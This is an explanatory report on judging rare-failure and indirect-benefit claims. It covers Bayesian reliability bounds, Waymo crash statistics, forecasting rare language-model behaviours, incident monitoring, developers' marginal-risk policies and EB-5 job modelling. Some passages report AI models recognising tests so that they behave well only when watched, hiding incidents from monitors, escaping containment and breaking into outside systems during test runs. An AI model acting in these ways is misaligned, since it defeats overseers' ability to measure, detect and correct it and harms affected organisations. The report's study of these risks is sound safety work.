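In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior belief that the evidence supports, and the method assumes the worst case for the rest. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes its use for claims that software has no faults or fails extremely rarely.

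For example, an assessor might be confident to degree θ that a system never fails in a certain way. If it does fail, the worst assumption is that its failure rate is just above the acceptable limit b, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean record. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least:

C = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

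The table uses this formula for a limit of 1 in a million.

| Confidence before testing that the system never fails | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |

The rule of three would require 3 million trials. Being 50% sure beforehand that the model never fails barely reduces that number, and being 90% sure cuts it by a factor of 4. But an AI developer could hardly claim that a model never fails. If it can claim only that the failure rate is probably below half the limit, every figure in the right-hand column doubles.

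Strong prior beliefs are also hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose method has produced n products, all of them successful. If the company knew nothing else, it should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten AI models without a disaster, this probability is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next model isn't safe. Even this assumes that the new model is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Combining a good development record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either would alone, but they don't think the improvement is dramatic.

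The method is more useful for deciding how fast to expand. Bishop and colleagues call their version "confidence bootstrapping". An operator starts with a small deployment and calculates the chance of getting through the next short period without a failure. If no failure occurs, the operator uses the longer record to justify a larger deployment. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 99% chance of running for another ten without one, even if the observer started with no knowledge of the system. This approach limits the operator's risk while there is little evidence, though it never proves that the system is ultra-reliable.

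### Self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This figure matches the rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

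By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
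| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

(The intervals here reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and treat the human figures as exact. The first three rows of counts follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided.)

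Chance can't explain reductions this large. The result for injuries has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction after 7.1 million miles, and the figure has barely changed with 38 times as much driving. The rear-end figure is lower partly because Waymo counts crashes regardless of who is at fault. A reporter for Understanding AI reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes for *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

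The human figures are more open to dispute. Waymo has to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, but people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to the US road safety regulator. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbags or serious injuries, so those reductions may be too low. But the serious-injury row depends on Waymo obtaining police reports, and some could be missing. The row has only three crashes, and five more crashes would cut the reduction from 95% to 86%.

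Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes. Its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own cars' rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo therefore reports a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), mainly because the human benchmark is higher there.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found the opposite order. It compared driverless cars with human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. Overall, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low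 Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes count as reportable may explain the difference. The two comparisons leave little doubt that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in these cities, but the size of the reduction depends a lot on the type of crash and the benchmark.

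Another objection is that average drivers include people who are drunk or tired, or who drive old cars. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data show that the age of the cars explains very little of the difference between Waymo and average drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles.

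Even a careful count can miss harm that the cars cause without touching anything. In October 2025, a Waymo took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and it also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. The second exclusion is fair, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too, but it means the comparison would miss the injuries in the truck even if it included freeways.

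### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even zero deaths would be only borderline significant. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. With one death, a fleet needs about 435 million miles to reach the confidence that 275 million would have given it with none. The national rate is also a poor benchmark, since it includes freeways and country roads.

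Waymo therefore still relies on a model to estimate the reduction in deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is an estimated risk reduction, and its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulation is.

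Before releasing new software, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using a safety case rather than crash counts. It uses the counts later to check whether that process is working. The counts combine all its software releases because each one has too few miles to judge separately.

### Predicting rare behavior in AI models

AI developers can collect trials much faster than Waymo can. If a model answers a billion queries in a day without a failure, its failure rate is below 3 in a billion by the rule of three. But at that limit, it could still average three failures a day. More daily traffic lowers the limit on failures per query, but not on total failures per day, which is what society cares about.

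Before release, a developer can run only a small fraction of the queries that the model will later receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from test queries to the rest. The method starts with the chance that each test query will produce the unwanted behavior, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a developer can sometimes calculate this chance even if the behavior never appears. Most queries have almost no chance of producing the behavior, so the danger comes from the few with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will tend to include worse ones.

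Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behavior, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10 million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in a million chance. Plotted on logarithmic axes, these points form a straight line. If the line continues, the worst of 10 million queries will have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The developer could estimate this from 10,000 queries that never produced the behavior. The researchers extend the line using extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century.

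This gets more information from each test than the rule of three does, because it uses how close the model came to failing. The forecast is still an estimate, and it will be wrong if the trend does not stay linear. It also depends on the test queries resembling real ones. The researchers studied changes in the number of queries but not in the kind. They hope that past queries are representative for many risks, and suggest building tests from earlier usage or small trial releases.

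### When the record no longer applies

A clean record applies only to the version of the model it was observed on. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. They see no way to become confident in the repair except by running the software for a long time afterwards. If a developer replaces its model every six months, no version can have a clean record longer than six months, which is too short to rule out a rate of up to six events a year.

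Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have extended conservative Bayesian inference to carry evidence across an update, but the developer has to assume that the update is an improvement. It may have little basis for that. If it is 95% confident in the old model's record and 80% confident that the new model is no worse, the two together support only about 76% confidence in the new one, assuming the two doubts are independent. (Testing the new model can add to this.)

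Tests may also mislead if the model can recognize them. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, that test isn't representative, however realistic it looks to people. If 10,000 tests find no bad behavior, but the model recognized 9,000 of them and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 1,000 are informative. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognized all of them, the tests provide no limit. Developers can reduce the problem by using records of real conversations, which give the model fewer clues, but they can't easily find out how many tests the model recognized. Some models may mention that they suspect a test, but a model can also suspect one without mentioning it.

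People who attack a model also change their methods, so the failure rate can rise while the model stays the same. The first five days of Anthropic's public demonstration passed without a full success. Assuming a constant failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would have given an even chance of at least one full success in the next five days. But the attackers were learning throughout, and four of them then fully succeeded. After someone publishes a method that works, the earlier record is almost useless for predicting what will happen next.

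### What incidents and silence can show

A single incident can be much stronger evidence than a year without one. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 refuted any claim that the barrier around them could not fail. It would also have counted heavily against a claim that failure was very unlikely. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an escape at 1 in 1,000 per year, while a critic expects one every two years on average. An escape within the first year has a 0.1% chance if the developer is right and about a 39% chance if the critic is right, so it would favor the critic by nearly 400 to 1. A year without an escape would favor the developer by only about 1.6 to 1.

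One incident still doesn't tell us the rate. A single event in a year is consistent with anything from about one every 40 years to more than five a year. Nor does it tell us how often an escape would lead to something worse. (Nuclear regulators have a formal method for estimating this from near misses.)

A developer can calculate how much imperfect monitoring weakens a clean record. If monitoring catches a fraction d of incidents and finds none in a year, the upper limit on the number that occurred is 3/d. That limit is about 3.3 if monitoring catches 90% of incidents, and 30 if it catches 10%. Before Anthropic reviewed its old transcripts, d was apparently close to zero for break-ins like the three the review found, so its clean record put almost no limit on their number.

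A developer can estimate d, the share of incidents its monitors find, by planting staged incidents in its logs. If the monitors find 45 out of 50, d is about 90%, though real incidents may be harder to spot, particularly if the model is hiding them. The developer should also wait before treating a recent month as free of incidents, because some come to light long after they happen.

Reports from outsiders can also help estimate how many incidents the developer has missed. Suppose the developer has found 20 incidents and outsiders have independently found 10, of which 5 are also on the developer's list. The developer caught half of the incidents that outsiders found, so it probably caught about half of all incidents, which would put the total at around 40. If some incidents are easier for everyone to notice, both lists will contain a disproportionate share of them, and the true total will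 be higher than this estimate.

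## Whether indirect effects should count

A safeguard has a direct effect when it changes what an AI system does, such as when a filter stops the system from answering an attacker's request for help with a weapon. An indirect effect is a change in risk that depends on how other people respond. For example, if a company uses an AI model to find a flaw in its software, the next attacker has one fewer way to break in only if the company repairs the flaw.

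Developers who argue that their work makes the world safer often have indirect effects in mind. The same people can also respond in ways that raise risk:

| Who responds | How this could lower risk | How this could raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers and attackers | Maintainers use the model to find and fix flaws | Attackers study the fixes and break into systems whose owners haven't installed them |
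| Competitors | Less careful companies lose customers, or copy the safeguards | Companies hurry to catch up, or train cheap copies on the model's answers |
| Investors and researchers | Revenue pays for safety research that others can use | Revenue attracts money for more companies and larger models |
| Users and staff | They learn what misuse looks like and report it | They take less care because they trust the safeguard |
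| Governments and the public | They prepare for AI-enabled attacks, which makes society more resilient | They assume that the developer has dealt with the problem |

Some indirect effects, such as repaired flaws, are easy to count, whereas a filter's direct effect on the risk of a pandemic is an estimate. Leaving indirect effects out of a safety case is also not always cautious, because it can make a safeguard look better than it is. For example, if blocked attackers move to another company's model, the filter prevents less harm than its direct effect suggests.

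### The net-benefit argument

In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from its models to be low in each of four categories. It concluded that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do useful things, such as making risk-reducing practices feasible and informing the world about AI.

With risks that low, Anthropic needed only modest benefits to outweigh them, but estimates of direct risk can change. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February and disclosed that contractors had used its models for eleven months without bioweapon filters. The higher the direct risk, the more the argument depends on the benefits, which are harder to establish.

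For an indirect benefit to offset a direct risk, five things have to be true:

1. The effect is real.
2. It would not have happened anyway.
3. It is attributable to this developer.
4. Somebody can estimate its size.
5. It may offset direct harm that falls on other people.

Developers often support the first claim by describing their own activities, such as publishing research, which doesn't show that anyone became safer. Sometimes they can show that others responded, which is better evidence. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic AI risks, that 11 others have adopted similar ones, and that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. But a framework is still several steps away from reducing risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers'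 Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

Even a real effect might have happened without the developer. The 12 frameworks followed an international summit in Seoul in 2024, so some companies might have written one without Anthropic's example. A developer that says rivals would build dangerous models if it stopped will find it especially hard to show that a benefit depended on it. If a rival would soon have released a similar model, defenders could have used that one, and most of the benefit would have happened anyway, along with the harm. The developer can reasonably answer that it behaves differently from its rivals, for instance by giving a new model to defenders first. But it can then count only the benefit from that difference, or the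 months by which the benefit came sooner.

Attribution is difficult because most indirect effects involve several parties. Suppose a developer supplies a model, a security firm uses it to find a flaw, and a volunteer writes the repair. Each can truthfully claim that the repair would not exist without them. The developer may reply that it can decide what to do without dividing the credit, by comparing what would happen if it acted with what would happen if it didn't. This works for a single decision, but not for a regulator who adds up several developers' claims to see whether total risk is acceptable.

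The size of an indirect effect is usually a guess. The forecasters who estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak at first differed by a factor of 200, and their question was more specific than how much one company's example changes its rivals' behavior. A defender of the net-benefit argument can point out that omitting an effect amounts to estimating it at zero, which is probably wrong too. A safety case should still err toward overstating risk, so the developer could count each indirect benefit at its lowest plausible value, which will often be zero, and each indirect harm at a high one.

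The last premise is partly a moral one, because the people who benefit may not be the people who get hurt. The three organizations whose systems Claude models broke into had not agreed to bear that risk in return for safety research. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, later wrote to Anthropic to press it about disclosure to affected parties and to ask whether the three incidents Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones. Governments do accept such trades when they approve vaccines that seriously injure a few people but protect many more. But a regulator makes that decision, not the manufacturer, and many countries compensate the people injured. Strangers have neither protection when a developer decides on its own authority that benefits elsewhere offset the harm to them.

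### How the accounting goes wrong

A developer can make an increase in risk look like a reduction by choosing a different baseline. Suppose risk would be 10 units a year without its model, 16 with the model but no safeguards, and 18 if a reckless rival led the market instead. With the model and its safeguards, risk is 12 units.

| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Risk with the protected model | Change |
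|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 12 | Up 20% |
| The same model without safeguards | 16 | 12 | Down 25% |
| A reckless rival leads | 18 | 12 | Down 33% |

The arithmetic in all three rows is correct. The middle row shows that the safeguards work, and the top row shows that the model still adds risk. The bottom row describes a hypothetical world that nobody can observe, and the developer chooses how reckless to assume the rival is.

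Two developers can also claim the same reduction. Suppose maintainers use models from companies A and B to fix software flaws, and risk falls from 100 units to 70. Either model alone would have brought it down to 75. If each company claims the whole reduction, they report a total of 60 units, although risk fell by only 30. If each claims only the reduction that would not have happened without it, they report 5 units each, and neither claims the other 20. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, makes the shares add up to 30 by averaging each participant's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. Company A contributes 25 units if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is 15, and so is B's. But the formula requires knowing what each company would have achieved alone, which nobody observed.

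Another fault is to count only the favorable effects. If a release has benefits of 3 and 2 units and harms of 4 and 2, it raises risk by 1 unit, but counting only the benefits gives a reduction of 5. A developer can make this mistake without intending to mislead. Suppose it studies eight indirect effects whose true size is zero, and its estimates are typically off by about 1 unit in either direction. About four will look beneficial by chance, and if the developer reports only those, it will claim a total reduction of about 3 units. It could avoid this by publishing the list of effects before it estimates any of them.

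Long causal chains add uncertainty at each link. A developer might claim that its revenue makes the world safer because revenue pays for safety research, the research produces better safeguards, the developer publishes them, rivals adopt them, and attackers then do less harm. If each of these five links independently has an 80% chance of holding, all five hold only 33% of the time. A link can also work in reverse, for example if rivals use the published safeguards to justify releasing more dangerous models sooner. If every link that fails works in reverse, the chain lowers risk only 54% of the time, so the developer would have little idea whether its revenue raises or lowers risk.

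### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what other available systems already create. Considering it is sensible because blocked attackers may be able to turn to a rival's unprotected model. But developers can use the same reasoning to justify weaker safeguards, and two leading companies have written versions of it into their policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets three conditions:

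- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The relevant clause does cover models at OpenAI's Critical level, but it lets OpenAI only weaken its safeguards, not drop them, and they must remain stronger than the rival's. In ordinary decisions, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

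The clause may not last in this form. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it. She also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A rival without such monitoring avoids that cost, so developers will probably be more tempted to use a clause like this one as safeguards become more expensive.

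Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, uses similar reasoning. The previous version committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic therefore separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its competitors do from the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry.

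The old policy already had an escape clause, so this was less of a break than it seemed. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The next version extended this to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself unconditionally. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that the change was massive because the old policy was plainly presented as unconditional.

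Williams and Freund point out that the starting point has also changed. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and adds to them if competitors add to theirs or if it has a clear lead. It has not lowered any safeguards already in place.

Anthropic requires more disclosure than OpenAI does. If it considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge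 when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

These rules make a weak argument easier to spot, but most of the information still comes from the company. Williams and Freund worry that an escape clause gives a developer "a perverse incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk was small". That incentive exists under any policy in which a small marginal risk helps to justify a release. Anthropic's definition also compares the company's risk with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but competitors respond to what Anthropic does, so their risk is not entirely unavoidable. If Anthropic's releases cause competitors to hurry, Anthropic has helped to create the baseline that makes its own contribution look small.

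### How risk can ratchet up

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. Suppose five developers each contribute 2 units of risk, for a total of 10. One loosens its safeguards and contributes 4 instead. The others do the same one at a time, and each measures the increase it causes against the total at that point.

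| Developer that loosens its safeguards | Total risk afterwards | Increase over the previous total | Increase over the original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 14 | 17% | 40% |
| Third | 16 | 14% | 60% |
| Fourth | 18 | 13% | 80% |
| Fifth | 20 | 11% | 100% |

Each developer adds the same 2 units, but the increase looks smaller every time because the baseline has grown. A rule that allowed increases of up to 20% would stop none of the five, and total risk would double. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would hardly help, since OpenAI could keep it by contributing 3.9 units instead of 4.

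A fixed baseline would prevent this, because the last column keeps rising. Both companies already use fixed baselines to judge whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) measures help with novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. They could judge their safeguards the same way. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic also estimated the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. By that measure, the first developer in the table would have to report 20 units instead of 12.

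Stelling and colleagues note that a stated limit on acceptable risk would also make any weakening visible, but all 12 companies in their review scored below 25% on defining such a limit.

It's not clear that a ratchet has started. In July, Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. It had also clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when its policy doesn't require it (Anthropic, 2026). By August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is the opposite of what we would expect from a ratchet. But a commentator told Axios that if everyone else slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be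 first to build AGI (AI that can do most of what people can). If competitors believe this, they have a reason not to slow down for long.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, under a program called Project Glasswing. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that the company restricted the release because the model is very good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of Anthropic's policy, describes the restriction as a separate judgement that the policy did not require. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

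Glasswing could support two claims. The first is that giving the model only to defenders is safer than giving it to everyone. This claim is easy to believe and concerns the direct effect of restricting access. The second is that the world is safer than it would be if Anthropic had never built the model. This claim needs the net-benefit argument, because building the model added risk. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

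To support the second claim, Anthropic would need to know how many attacks the project prevents, and the number of flaws it finds could be a poor guide to that. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Stage | Number | Why the next number is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 1,000 | Some are harmless or already known, and maintainers don't have time for all the rest |
| Flaws fixed | 400 | Attackers would never have discovered or used most of them |
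| Fixed flaws that attackers would have used | 12 | Attackers find another way in, or target owners who haven't installed the fix |
| Attacks prevented | 3 | |

Anthropic and its partners can count the first two directly, and outside experts can check a sample. They would have to estimate the third, perhaps from how often attackers used similar flaws in the past. Nobody can count attacks that didn't happen, so the last number needs a comparison group. (Three could still be a great achievement if one of the attacks would have shut down a hospital system.)

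The June expansion might provide such a group. Analysts could compare break-ins at the first members with break-ins at the later members before they joined. The comparison would be rough, because the first members may have been bigger targets or had better security, and serious break-ins may be too rare to show a difference. It could also understate the benefit, since a fix to widely used software also protects organizations outside the project. If Anthropic expands the project again, it could remove the differences in size and security by choosing at random which of several equally suitable organizations join first.

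The project's value also depends on how soon attackers get a model as capable as Mythos Preview. If they get one within months, then without the repairs they might find and exploit 30% of the flaws, instead of the 3% in the table, so the repairs would prevent 30 attacks instead of 3. Anthropic could then claim a much larger benefit. But if attackers got that model sooner because competitors were hurrying to match Anthropic's, Anthropic would have helped make some of those 30 attacks possible.

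## How job-creation, energy and climate programmes test claimed indirect effects

For decades, governments have granted visas, subsidies and carbon credits to people who claim that their projects had indirect effects, such as creating jobs at other companies, changing how households use energy, or stopping somebody else from cutting down a forest. Officials had to decide which effects to credit, what evidence to accept and who should check it. In some cases, researchers later measured what had happened.

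### Visas in exchange for jobs

EB-5, a US program that offers permanent residence to foreign investors, is the closest match to an AI developer's claim of indirect benefits. An investor puts at least $1.05 million into a new business, or $800,000 if the project is in a rural or high-unemployment area or is public infrastructure. Each investment must create at least 10 full-time jobs. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs the program and checks the claims.

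The evidence investors need depends on how they take part. According to the Commerce Department's *Estimating the Investment and Job Creation Impact of the EB-5 Program*, investors acting alone can count only direct jobs at the business itself, which they can prove with payroll records and the forms that employers fill in for each new worker. Most investors instead pool their money through a regional center, an organization that USCIS has approved to promote growth in an area. These investors can also count indirect jobs at the project's suppliers, and "induced" jobs that exist because all these workers spend their wages. Payroll records can't prove an induced job, since nobody knows which waiter or shop assistant has a job because of the project.

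Investors therefore estimate indirect jobs. The 1992 law that created regional centers allowed "reasonable methodologies", and the regulations gave examples such as multiplier tables and feasibility studies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Immigrant Investor Program* (2015) that about 95% of applicants were using economic models by 2015. USCIS economists told GAO that investors generally claimed indirect jobs because modelling jobs was easier than documenting direct ones.

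The usual tool is an input-output model, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from the others. Suppose every dollar of sales requires 30 cents of purchases from local suppliers, who in turn spend 30 cents of each dollar they receive on their own suppliers, and so on. One dollar of spending then leads to total sales of:

1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ $1.43

Real models do this for many industries at once, add the workers' spending, and convert sales into jobs. IIUSA's *Economic Impacts of EB-5 Immigration Program 2012* (2020), a study from the program's trade association, gives modeled results for all EB-5 spending in 2012:

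| Type of job | Modeled jobs | Per 100 direct jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19,173 | 100 |
| Indirect | 8,510 | 44 |
| Induced | 15,129 | 79 |
| Total | 42,812 | 223 |

The multiplier is 42,812 / 19,173, or about 2.23. At that rate, a project with 100 direct jobs could claim 223 jobs in total and support 22 investors instead of 10.

An input-output model takes the spending as given and calculates how many jobs it would support. It doesn't show whether the spending would have happened anyway, or whether the new workers left other jobs. The choice of region also affects the result, because a national multiplier counts purchases from suppliers anywhere in the country. GAO warned that earlier studies of EB-5 may have overstated its impact by using national multipliers, which IIUSA's figures also use.

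These models also cannot predict when or where the indirect jobs will appear. Location mattered for EB-5 because about 90% of investors were paying the lower minimum, which Congress had introduced to bring jobs to areas of greatest need. USCIS told GAO that it saw no need to verify where the jobs were, because the law allowed models that could not locate them and the rules already required the business itself to operate mainly in such an area.

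### Who gets credit for a job

GAO examined one project in which about 450 investors supplied 30% of the money, or $225 million out of nearly $750 million. How many jobs they created depends on the method of counting:

| Method | Jobs credited to the investors |
|---|---|
| Every job modeled for the whole project | 10,500 |
| The minimum of 10 per investor, which USCIS used in its national statistics | 4,500 |
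| A share in proportion to the investors' money | 3,150 |
| The project would have gone ahead without them | 0 |

USCIS let the investors claim all 10,500 jobs, or about 23 each, so all 450 qualified for permanent residence. With proportional shares, only 315 would have qualified. USCIS officials responded that a project might not be viable without EB-5 money, though they lacked the resources to verify this for each one. If this project would have failed without EB-5 money, the correct row of the table is 10,500, but if another lender would have replaced that money, the correct row is zero. Assigning proportional shares doesn't settle which of these is true.

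A USCIS official also told GAO that in about 160 industries, $500,000 alone could not create 10 jobs. In pharmaceuticals, for example, it creates about five. This shortfall is a reason for Congress to reconsider the 10-job requirement, but it does not show that the investors' money created the other five jobs.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security had criticized the program in 2013. According to GAO, the inspector general found that USCIS lacked the expertise to review the models thoroughly and could only speculate about how foreign investment affected the economy. USCIS also could not determine whether investors' own funds had created any jobs, because investors could claim jobs that other people's money had paid for.

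USCIS responded by expanding from 9 reviewers to 58 reviewers and 22 economists, and by giving the economists access to the Commerce Department's multipliers. GAO then accepted these multipliers as a reasonable way to verify claims under the law. Economists can use them to check an applicant's calculation, but not to confirm that the jobs exist.

GAO was more critical of how USCIS reported the program's overall results, which it said was not "valid and reliable". USCIS had claimed at least 73,730 jobs by 2014, which it calculated by multiplying the number of investors who had completed the program by 10. The total could be too low, since many investors reported more than 10 jobs each, or too high, for example if the projects would have gone ahead anyway.

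The inspector general had asked for a comprehensive review, and USCIS commissioned one from the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department calculated "expected" jobs from the economic analyses prepared for the projects, so its review could correct mistakes in how applicants had used the models, but the result was still an estimate. GAO noted that the review would also leave out the program's costs.

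### A cap that hardly binds

Congress tightened the rules in 2022, so investors can now meet only 90% of the job requirement with indirect jobs, a category that includes induced ones. In *An Investment Worth Making* (2022), the law firm K&L Gates gives the example of a development that leads to 30 new jobs in the shops that move in. The firm says only nine of them would count toward the 10 an investor needs.

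The tenth job has to be direct, but the investor may estimate that one too. Real Estate Roundtable (2022), an industry group, explained that the direct job "can be 'modeled'" and that nobody has to produce a wage record for a particular employee. So the cap limits what kind of jobs the investor can claim but does not require anyone to observe a job. The cap is also easy to meet, since 45% of the modeled jobs in IIUSA's figures for 2012 were direct and the law now requires only 10%.

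Construction lasting less than two years has a stricter cap of 75%. Direct jobs on these projects count in proportion to how long they last, so 100 jobs lasting 18 months count as 75. Such jobs previously didn't count. IIUSA (2022) concluded that the new provisions seemed to let more construction projects qualify.

In July 2026, the government proposed further rules in USCIS's *EB-5 Reform and Integrity Act of 2022* (2026). Investors would have to show that the jobs would not exist "but for" their money, which USCIS says clarifies its current policy. The proposal would also exclude two kinds of claim.

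Some developers claim jobs from visitor spending, such as restaurant jobs that they attribute to guests at a new hotel. USCIS argues that a model can't separate spending caused by the hotel from other spending. The agency once objected on similar grounds to counting the employees of businesses that rent space in a new building, and in 2018 it stopped accepting those jobs because it considered the connection too tenuous. Congress allowed them again in 2022, provided the tenants had not moved existing jobs.

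The other is jobs paid for with bridge financing. A developer might build with a bank loan and later repay it with investors' money, so the jobs existed before the investors paid anything. But the developer may have started building only because it expected that money. Some applicants had described loans of ten years or more as bridges. USCIS accepts that bridge loans may have credible uses, and asked for comments on limiting their length and size instead of excluding them.

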